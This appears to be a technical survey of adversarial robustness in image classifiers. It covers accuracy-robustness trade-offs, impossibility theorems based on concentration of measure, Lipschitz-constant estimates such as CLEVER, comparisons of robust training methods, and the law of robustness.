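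They prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at this radius. Consider inputs whose first feature is +1 but whose weak features point to −1. Without an attack, these are the 5% of examples labelled −1 that have a misleading first feature. Under attack, they are the 95% of examples labelled +1 that have a correct first feature. The classifier cannot distinguish the two groups. If it labels more than 20% of these inputs +1, its ordinary error exceeds 20% of 5%, which is 1%. To keep 99% ordinary accuracy, it can therefore be right on at most 20% of the attacked examples, and 20% of 95% is 19%. The classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points here.

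Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. A normal distribution is unbounded, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close. The attack radius of 2η also equals the distance between the two classes' average weak features, whereas the usual radii for images are well below half the smallest measured distance between images with different labels. This is a good reply to the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable in general. But Tsipras and colleagues also argue, without relying on overlapping classes, that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training removes.

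### Theorems that seem to rule robustness out

Other researchers prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain distributions of high-dimensional data. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions almost all of a sphere or cube lies close to any set that fills half of it.

The simplest version comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and distance runs along the surface. For one class, let V be its highest density divided by the density of inputs spread evenly over the sphere. Suppose that the classifier gives this class's label to at most half the sphere. Then a random input from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability of at least

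1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

To prove this, take the part of the sphere where the classifier gives any other label, which covers at least half the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, of all sets that cover at least half the sphere, a half sphere has the smallest area within ε of it. That area is at least 1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface, so the points within ε of another label cover at least as much. Safe inputs must be in the remainder, which covers at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface, so the fraction of the class that is safe is at most V times this bound.

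With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the remainder is about 1.3 ten-millionths of the sphere. If the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2 and fewer than three inputs in ten million are safe. If the class instead fills only the part of that half sphere within 84° of its centre, it covers about three billionths of the sphere, so V is about 300 million and the bound is far below zero. All inputs in the class can then be safe, because a classifier that gives the whole half sphere this label has its boundary 6° away from the class, a distance of 0.105, which is more than ε.

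Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound for pixel values between 0 and 1. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the ℓ2 formula. With the correction, the probability is at least 1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. For U = 1 and ε = 1 this is more than 99%. But if all 3,072 values of every image in the class lie between 0.05 and 0.95, U is at least 10¹⁴⁰ and the bound is useless. The ℓ∞ formula is the same, and at ε = 8/255 it is negative even for U = 1. A better proof would not help much, because if a classifier just checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5, only about 6% of the cube lies within 8/255 of its boundary.

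*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a generator turns d normally distributed random numbers into each image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no label covers more than half the images, a change of size t can give at least 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/(2L²)) of the images another label. For t = 2L this lower bound is 83%, while a typical image has a length of about √d after rescaling.

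Assuming a continuous generator already excludes separated classes. Such a generator can gradually turn any of its images into any other, so the true label has to change somewhere between two images with different labels. Fawzi and colleagues also allow generators that jump, but then their bound doesn't cover changes smaller than the jump. They point out that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with many random inputs cannot describe natural images.

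They also prove that if a classifier keeps its label for every generated image within a distance r of x, then a modified classifier is robust at x to arbitrary changes smaller than r/2. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. After a change smaller than r/2, the nearest generated image is still less than r from x.

### Separated classes and small errors

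Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extends the argument to a wide family of distributions, including normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres, but only for classifiers that make some mistakes. If a classifier mislabels a share e of a class, its robust accuracy on that class starts to collapse once ε exceeds σ · √(2 ln(1/e)), if not sooner, where σ measures how spread out the class is. For σ = 1, this threshold is 3.0 at an error rate of 1% and 5.3 at one in a million, and it is infinite only at zero error. Dohmatob saw a similar collapse in one network trained on MNIST, but this doesn't show that every classifier must be vulnerable.

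Even when the classes are separated, a small error rate can prevent a classifier from being robust. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies two classes on concentric spheres. Suppose their radii are 1 and 1.3. A classifier that checks whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre is always right and is robust at every radius below 0.15. But in 3,072 dimensions, Dohmatob's bound implies that if a classifier mislabels 0.1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to a mistake is at most about 0.09. For the bound to allow an average of 0.15, the error rate would have to be below roughly one in 65 billion. *Adversarial Spheres* concludes that such results don't make defence impossible, but that it would require classifiers to generalize better. The existence theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't cover classifiers that are almost perfect.

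### Real images fill little of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that robustness is possible only if the data occupy a small volume. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and some classifier is correct and robust at ℓ2 radius ε on at least a share 1 − δ of them. Then, for at least one class, at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs lie in a set whose volume is at most C · e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the region with that class's label.

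Correctly and robustly classified inputs must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class. Shrinking the radius of a unit ball by ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε). By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, any other region inside the ball loses at least as large a share of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, an ε of 0.01 reduces the volume by a factor of more than 10¹³. With so many dimensions, a class can meet this volume requirement just by staying slightly away from the boundary.

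Two classes could occupy the same small volume, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class must have its own set that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. The condition is the same as r-separation with r = ε when both shares are zero, and larger shares allow for a few conflicting images like those that Yang and colleagues had to remove.

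Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on real images. They used flips, rotations and other edits to produce at least 30,000 images per class, then enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about 10^(−1,067). The cube theorem makes no prediction for volumes this small. But each class had only 300 original photographs, so the boxes probably underestimate the true volumes. A box around all 15 kinds of seed together was also tiny, about 10^(−574), which suggests that the volumes are small largely because of what all the photographs have in common, not because of differences between classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are also separated.

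Attacks still got easier at higher resolutions. The typical change per pixel value needed to fool one classifier of the seed photographs on 90% of images fell from 0.0013 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0004 at 400 × 400. This does not prove that high dimension is the cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this changes the best achievable robustness only by rescaling the distances. But ordinary networks became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which must be a result of how they were trained.

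### Distances between samples

Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, but their theorem is about all images of each class. They acknowledge this difference but expect close pairs with different labels to be too rare to appear in test sets. Their measurements are weak evidence for this, because in many dimensions even samples from overlapping classes are far apart.

For example, suppose we draw 50,000 points from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000 as before. The ℓ∞ distance between two points is the largest of about 10,000 coordinate differences, so every pair is almost certainly more than 4 apart. By Yang and colleagues' measurement, r would be above 2, more than 30 times the attack radius of 0.06. Yet no classifier with 99% accuracy on this distribution has more than 19% robust accuracy.

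As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, while the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance was still more than twice the attack radius of 0.031, so the existence theorem also applies to the randomly labelled images, even though nobody can predict random labels for new images. The measured distances also don't rule out the true label changing within the attack radius, which seems to happen for about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images.

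To show that standard networks can be robust classifiers, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. The CIFAR-10 network had 99.99% accuracy under attacks of size 0.031. Such a network can therefore fit all the known images robustly, but it might not be robust on new ones. In the same paper, networks trained by the usual robust methods, without the test images, stayed below 53%.

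The construction in the proof doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the distance to every possible image of a class. If we use only the training images instead, we get a nearest-neighbour classifier. It is robust on the training images, but a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. To rule this out, we would also have to know that new images are close to training images with the same label, which we can't infer from the measured gaps.

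*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network may have to be much larger to be robust on new images than on its training images. For N separated training images with d values each, a network with roughly N · d adjustable numbers can be correct and robust on all of them. But for some separated classes, a low robust error on new inputs requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. This can happen even if a flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose the examples of one class lie just above the white squares of a chessboard and those of the other lie just below the black squares. The board separates the classes, but it is very close to every example. A robust boundary has to follow the pattern of squares, and the number of squares grows exponentially with d. The paper does not show that photographs are arranged like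 this. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required size is exponential in k instead.

Finding the classifier can also take too many examples or too much computation. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) bounds how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary from the most accurate one, but extending this bound to finite data takes up to 1/ε^(3d) samples in d dimensions. For ε = 0.1, that is a million samples in two dimensions and a billion in three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Such algorithms use the data only through approximate averages. An ordinary classifier for the same problem can be easy to learn.

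### A different radius for every image

A single r depends on the closest pair of differently labelled images in the data, even if most images are much farther from any image with a different label. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) let the required robustness vary from point to point. They consider two-class problems in which an input's label may be uncertain. The most accurate possible classifier gives each real input its more likely label, and they extend it to every other input by using the label of the nearest real input.

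For a real input x, they require the label to stay the same at every point that is closer to x than to any real input with the other label (or with both labels equally likely). The extended classifier meets this requirement because every such point is closer to x's side than to the other. If the nearest input on the other side is at distance D from x, the region includes everything within D/2 of x. An image 0.2 from the other class is robust at radii below 0.1, and an image 0.8 away is robust at radii below 0.4. With only two classes and no uncertain labels, this is the same classifier as in the proof by Yang and colleagues, where r is the robust radius of only the least robust images.

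Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the classifier loses no accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have a larger robust region around every input. It keeps its accuracy because the required robust region shrinks where the classes are close together. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier would stay accurate but have very little guaranteed robustness around many inputs. Anyone who needs robustness at a fixed radius still has to accept the loss of accuracy.

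Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also show that existing methods can learn this classifier with enough data. With n training examples, a majority vote among the k nearest approaches it if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. For ordinary accuracy, k must also grow more slowly than n, but it can grow without limit at any slower rate. Robustness needs more votes because the classifier has to be right everywhere in a region, not just at most points. If k is only proportional to log n, the risk of a wrong majority in any one neighbourhood shrinks as n grows, but the number of neighbourhoods increases, so wrong majorities can keep appearing somewhere. They prove that this happens for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 that have the positive label with probability x. Their guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't establish how many images would be enough for a dataset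 like CIFAR-10.

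## Are classifiers with smaller local Lipschitz constants more robust in practice?

The scores of robustly trained networks change much more slowly near test images than those of ordinary networks. But among robustly trained networks, the one with the smallest local Lipschitz constant is often not the most robust, because robustness also depends on the margin. Exact local constants are infeasible to compute for large networks, so the experiments use estimates.

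### Searching for the steepest change

Yang and colleagues estimated the fixed-centre constant at each test image x by searching for an altered image x′ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

|f(x) − f(x′)|₁ / |x − x′|∞.

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the class scores, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. If the largest pixel change is 0.03 and three scores change by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and no others change, the ratio is 0.9/0.03 = 30. The search takes ten steps of size ε/5, each in a direction that raises the ratio, and keeps x′ within ε of x. The "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the average ratio found over all test images.

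The search can miss the steepest change, so the result is a lower bound. The average can also hide large differences between images. For example, nine images with a constant of 1 and one with a constant of 271 have the same average as ten images with a constant of 28 each.

### Sampling slopes at random

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced another estimate, called CLEVER, which does not depend on an attack and works for large networks. It concerns the winning class's lead over a rival within a distance R of the image:

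1. Choose random points in the ball and compute the slope of the lead at each.
2. Sort the slopes into batches and keep the largest in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima. The upper end is the estimate of the local constant.
4. Divide the lead at the image by this estimate. The result, capped at R, is the CLEVER score.

The third step is included because the largest slope in a sample is usually below the true maximum. If the batch maxima cluster just below 10, the fitted distribution might end at 10.3, and a lead of 2 would give a score of 2/10.3, or about 0.19.

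The CLEVER score estimates a certified radius but is not a certificate, because the estimated constant can be too small if the random points miss a steep region. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's output is flat around a photograph but drops sharply once the photograph has moved 0.1 in one direction. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, fewer than one random point in 10²⁷ lies that far in that direction. All the sampled slopes would be zero, and the CLEVER score would be the maximum, 0.5. A gradient search that starts in the flat part would also miss the drop, because the gradient there is zero.

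### Hidden slopes

Goodfellow raised a related objection, to which several of the researchers behind CLEVER replied. Some defences use gradient masking, which hides a network's slopes from attackers without making it more robust. His example was a staircase function that rounds pixel values before they reach the network. The rounded value is constant between steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and CLEVER overestimates the robustness. But at the edge of a step, a tiny change makes the value jump. For example, if we keep only the first three of the eight bits that store a brightness value, 95 becomes 64 but 96 stays 96.

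Weng, Zhang and colleagues reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know about the rounding and can compute slopes as if it were absent. Their method rounds the image and then uses the network's slope at the rounded image. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with the second-highest class as the rival. The average CLEVER score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with three-bit rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the defences no longer raised it.

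This answers the objection for a known rounding step, but not for a network that has flat regions of its own, as in the example above. The outputs of a classifier that rounds its input can jump, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the theorem behind CLEVER does not apply to it. The result is closer to the robustness of the network without the rounding, which Weng and colleagues call intrinsic robustness. The CLEVER scores were below the average distance at which an attack succeeded on the undefended network (0.206). A valid lower bound must pass this check, but a score that is somewhat too high can also pass, because closer adversarial examples may exist.

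Weng and colleagues also use curvature to improve the theoretical bound. If g is the lead at the image, b its slope there and a the largest curvature in the ball, the lead at distance t is at least g − bt − at²/2. This gives

certified radius = (√(b² + 2ag) − b) / a, capped at R.

For the earlier lead of 3 − t − t², b is 1 and a is 2. This gives the exact radius, (√13 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.30, whereas the slope bound gave 1. Results were mixed when the curvature was estimated from samples. On a small CIFAR network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82% of images when the rival was the second-highest class, but for only 24% when the rival was a random class.

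### Ten ways to train a network

Yang and colleagues used their gradient search in 2020 to compare several training methods. Gradient regularization penalizes steep slopes, and local linear regularization penalizes departures from a straight-line approximation near each training image. Robust self-training (RST) combines the ordinary loss with λ times the loss on adversarial examples. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, weighted by β, for the difference between the network's outputs at a training image and at an altered copy chosen to make that difference large.

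The table shows eight of their ten CIFAR-10 networks. The attack was a ten-step gradient search with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. It is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

| Training | Empirical constant | Unaltered test images | Test images under attack | Training images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Local linear regularization | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% |
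| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 94.30% |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 75.84% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% |

The results at the two extremes fit the theory well. Ordinary training gave the largest local Lipschitz constant and zero accuracy under attack, while TRADES with β = 6 gave the smallest constant and the highest accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two measures are mostly correlated.

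The correlation comes mainly from the difference between robust and fragile networks. A rank correlation is 1 if a smaller constant always goes with higher accuracy under attack, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. From their figures, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.68 for all ten networks but only 0.11 for the seven trained with TRADES, RST or adversarial training. Seven networks are too few to rule out a relation, but among these the constant was a poor guide to which was more robust.

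The other datasets have similar exceptions. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularization had a constant of 887 and 62.14% accuracy under attack, while TRADES with β = 1 had a constant of 2,145 and 79.90% accuracy. On MNIST, the smaller of two network designs had a constant of 2.87 and 93.68% accuracy under attack when trained with TRADES at β = 6, compared with 8.84 and 97.21% with adversarial training.

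### Equal constants, different margins

Gradient regularization and TRADES with β = 1 gave almost the same constant on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under attack was twice as high with TRADES. Margins can explain such a difference. With a constant of 28, a change of 0.031 in the image can move the scores by at most 28 × 0.031 ≈ 0.87 in total, so the gap between any two classes' scores can't change by more than that. Such a change therefore can't alter the prediction for an image with a margin of 1, but it may for an image with a margin of 0.5.

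Yang and colleagues did not report margins, but their results imply a limit on the average margin of some images. Under attack, the gradient-regularized network's accuracy fell from 80.74% to 21.32%, so 59.4% of the test images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. The margin at each of these images was at most 0.031 times its local Lipschitz constant. This product averages about 0.88 over all test images, so the images that became misclassified had an average margin of at most 0.88/0.594 ≈ 1.5, assuming the search found the steepest changes.

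The two networks may also differ in the scale of their scores, or in how much of the measured change could change the predicted label. Dividing each image's Lipschitz constant by its margin would remove the effect of scale.

Gradient masking could also make the overall correlation look stronger than it is. Both the attack and the search for the local Lipschitz constant follow the network's gradients. If masking obscures the gradients, the estimated constant will be too low and the measured accuracy under attack too high.

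### Dropout and the gap between training and test images

Adversarial training protected 93.45% of the CIFAR-10 training images from the attack but only 43.51% of the test images. Yang and colleagues see this generalization gap as one reason why real networks fall short of the robust classifier in their existence theorem. They say that ordinary training and the two regularization methods generalize much better. This comparison means little for accuracy under attack, since the ordinary network has no gap only because the attack succeeded on every training and test image.

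They then added dropout to the robust methods. Each cell in the table gives the result without dropout first, then the result with it.

| Training | SVHN, constant | SVHN, under attack | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16.51 / 11.68 | 54.17% / 57.90% | 26.23 / 31.59 | 43.51% / 43.07% |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.17 / 17.59 | 51.39% / 55.22% | 23.80 / 34.45 | 41.75% / 40.24% |
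| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.15 / 4.99 | 54.37% / 62.41% | 22.42 / 14.69 | 46.63% / 49.01% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.20 / 3.30 | 58.12% / 63.24% | 13.05 / 8.13 | 48.58% / 52.32% |

Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the constant for adversarial training and RST. Still, in all eight comparisons, the network with the smaller constant was more accurate under attack. This is better evidence for a link than the comparison between training methods, because each pair of networks was trained with the same loss function. It doesn't show that the smaller constant caused the higher accuracy, since dropout may have affected both separately.

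Dropout narrowed the generalization gap in every case, but a gap can narrow because training accuracy falls, which is not an improvement. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 42.65 to 26.49 percentage points, mostly because accuracy under attack fell by more than 12 points on training images. Accuracy under attack on test images rose by less than 4 points.

### A confident answer can still be fragile

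A large margin alone, like a small local Lipschitz constant alone, doesn't show that a classifier is robust. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and a training loss arbitrarily close to zero at an image where its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. Their example has two classes. The predicted class scores A − n·t, where t is how far the image has moved in one chosen direction, and the other class always scores 0. The margin is A, the constant is n, and the label flips at a distance of A/n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the classifier is 99.995% confident, but a change of 0.01 flips the label. With A = 10,000 and the same n, the distance is 10, so a large constant doesn't make the label fragile if the margin is large enough.

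Asante and colleagues used this idea to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. For each training image, they made an edited copy, for example by flipping or cropping it, and divided the change in the network's scores by the ℓ2 distance between the two images. They then created adversarial examples only for the images with the highest ratios. On CIFAR-10, selecting 20% of the images this way gave 38.49% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, compared with 36.09% from attacking every training image. Selecting images by margin gave 31.92%, no better than selecting them at random (31.95%).

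They prove that the ratio cannot exceed the local constant if the edited copy lies inside the ball where the constant applies. But flips and crops usually move a photograph much farther in pixel distance than the attack is allowed to. The experiment therefore suggests that sensitivity to ordinary edits helps in selecting training images, but it doesn't test the constant within the attack radius.

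Khan and colleagues put several final classifiers, including a prototype classifier and a linear one, on the same network, which separates the effect of the network's Lipschitz constant from that of the final classification step. With an ordinary network on MNIST, an attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.57 to flip the prototype classifier's label, but only 0.91 to flip the linear classifier's. The Lipschitz penalty raised these distances to 2.93 and 1.79. On CIFAR-10, however, the distance for the prototype classifier was 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

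One reason may be that the CIFAR-10 network rarely satisfied the condition. Khan and colleagues found that 95% of the random pairs they checked violated the target constant of 0.032, compared with 25% on MNIST. A penalty ten times stronger reduced violations on CIFAR-10 to 40% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%. Another reason is that the penalty can move the mapped images closer to the boundary between prototypes, which can cancel the benefit of a smaller constant.

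Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake in their early experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the quantity that the attack maximized, which hindered the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were.

### Setting the global constant before training

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a fixed upper bound L on the global Lipschitz constant and tested them with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The last column of the table shows the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack, calculated as accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

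| Bound L | Unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Under attack | Correct labels that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 75% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 66% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 54% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 48% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 37% |

Correct labels were harder to change in networks with a smaller bound. But the network with L = 1 misclassified so many images before any perturbation that its robust accuracy was lower than that of the network with L = 4. Whether a smaller constant made the networks more robust therefore depends on whether "more robust" means that correct labels are harder to change or that robust accuracy is higher.

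The bound affects these networks through the training loss, where L plays the same role as the temperature used by Béthune and colleagues. Chiron and colleagues use this equivalence to choose L automatically. After each pass through the training data, their method compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on separate images, then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, and accuracy under attack was 43.29%. This value of L makes the confidence accurate but does not maximize robustness. By also requiring larger margins in the loss, they raised accuracy under attack to 53.04%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.59% to 76.93%.

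A network trained adversarially without a Lipschitz bound did better than all of these networks, with 86.99% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.88% under the same attack. The network with L = 32 had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy under attack was 20 percentage points lower. High accuracy under attack therefore does not require a known, small global Lipschitz constant.

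### Attacks and certificates at the same radius

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack, 74%, is about 34 percentage points above the highest certified accuracy given earlier.

ℓ2 attacks usually have a radius of 0.5, or 127.5/255. The best network of Hu and colleagues has 55.8% certified robust accuracy at the smaller radius of 108/255, so its certified accuracy at 0.5 can be no higher. The adversarially trained network of Chiron and colleagues, though fairly small, has 61.88% accuracy under attack at 0.5.

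These gaps don't measure how much a global bound lowers accuracy, because they compare different networks trained in different ways. Brau and colleagues report that the 74% network was trained with 300 million generated images. Comparing certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same network is more informative. For the globally robust network of Leino and colleagues, the two differed by only about 11 percentage points at 36/255 in ℓ2. For the network with L = 128 in the table above, only 0.77% of test images had a certificate at 36/255, although 32.76% survived the attack at the much larger radius of 0.5. A global bound can thus be fairly informative or almost useless, depending on how the network was trained.

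For any finite set of images, a global bound can in principle certify as much as local bounds do, so the gaps don't show that a global bound rules out high robust accuracy either. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues report that generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and cite a study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points. Improving accuracy under attack also takes a lot of computation. Training the 74% network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and by the trend Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many.

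## Does fitting the data smoothly require a larger model?

For some high-dimensional distributions, a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than to fit them at all. This limits how smoothly a small model can fit such data. A large model is not necessarily smooth, though, and the result gives no reliable estimate of how large an image classifier must be to fit its data smoothly.

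### The law of robustness

Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take d times as many, where d is the number of dimensions of an input. If a model with p parameters fits n examples below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 must be, up to constants and logarithms, at least

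(gap / σ) · √(nd/p).

Labels here are numbers between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average squared error of the best possible prediction, and the gap is how far the model's training error is below σ². If a coin toss decides whether each label is +1 or −1, the best prediction is always 0 and σ² is 1. A model with a training error of 0.5 must have memorized some of the tosses. Wrong labels in real datasets have a similar effect. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

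Such a law can hold only if the labels are noisy. If the label were an image's average brightness, one smooth function with few parameters would fit any number of images. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images and d = 784. With the images rescaled to a typical length of 1, √(nd/p) takes these values:

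| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (n) | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million (nd) | 1 |

The constants omitted from the table greatly affect the bounds. Peter (2026) gives explicit constants in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, without trying to optimize them. For MNIST with 60,000 parameters, they reduce the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from 28 to at most 0.028. This is weaker than the trivial bound of 1, which holds for any function that outputs +1 at one point of a ball of radius 1 and −1 at another. The law therefore describes how the required model size grows with n and d, but proves nothing useful about MNIST.

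### Why a smooth function cannot fit noise

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value at nearly every input. A distribution satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

Pr( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · e^(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1 satisfy the condition with c = 1. In 784 dimensions, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.2 or more on at most three inputs in ten million. With L = 28, the bound is above 1, so it no longer limits how often the function differs from its average by that much.

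For coin-toss labels and an exact fit, the argument has four steps:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose that its average is at most 0. To output +1 it must exceed its average by at least 1, which happens with a probability of at most 2 · e^(−d/(2cL²)). If the average is above 0, the same holds for −1.
2. About half of the n examples have the difficult label. The probability that the function fits all of them is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
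3. For a family of N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. It is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd / ln N).
4. A model with p parameters has infinitely many settings, but rounding each parameter to one of, say, 1,000 values hardly changes the output. This leaves N = 1,000^p functions, so ln N is about 6.9p, and L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

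Rounding works only if the parameters have a limited size. Otherwise a single number could encode a choice from an enormous list of functions, and Bubeck and Sellke use this to build a three-layer network that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks still obey the law, up to a logarithmic factor. Each neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has no bend sharper than 2L, however large the weights are.

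The law is also close to the best possible. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so a function with a smooth bump at each training example, like the cones of Huster and colleagues, can fit any labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, because the function has to store d numbers for each of the n training images and one for its label.

### What the law predicts for real images

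Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who had trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks on MNIST. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With d = 784, the law would suggest 47 million parameters, far more than these networks needed.

Images do not vary freely in all 784 dimensions, though, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives between 0.9 and 9 million parameters. This range overlaps with the experimental results, but it is so wide that the overlap is weak evidence. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on test images, while the law is about training error and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

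For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values. The law would then require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. But they also cite an estimate of 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. Such estimates may be too low for this purpose, since a distribution confined to a smaller region behaves as if it had more dimensions. The law can't be used to tell whether existing networks are too small until someone can measure the right dimension.

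### Why classifiers need a different law

The law compares a model's outputs with the labels as numbers, but a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Suppose a two-class classifier fits every coin-toss label with a score of +0.01 or −0.01. Its training accuracy is perfect, but its average squared error is 0.98, only 0.02 below the noise level of 1. The law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is therefore 50 times smaller than for a model that outputs exactly +1 and −1. *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions an extension by Das and colleagues to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. That extension still concerns the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which can be changed by rescaling the scores without changing any predicted class.

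von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. It depends only on the labels. A larger S plays the role of a smaller Lipschitz constant.

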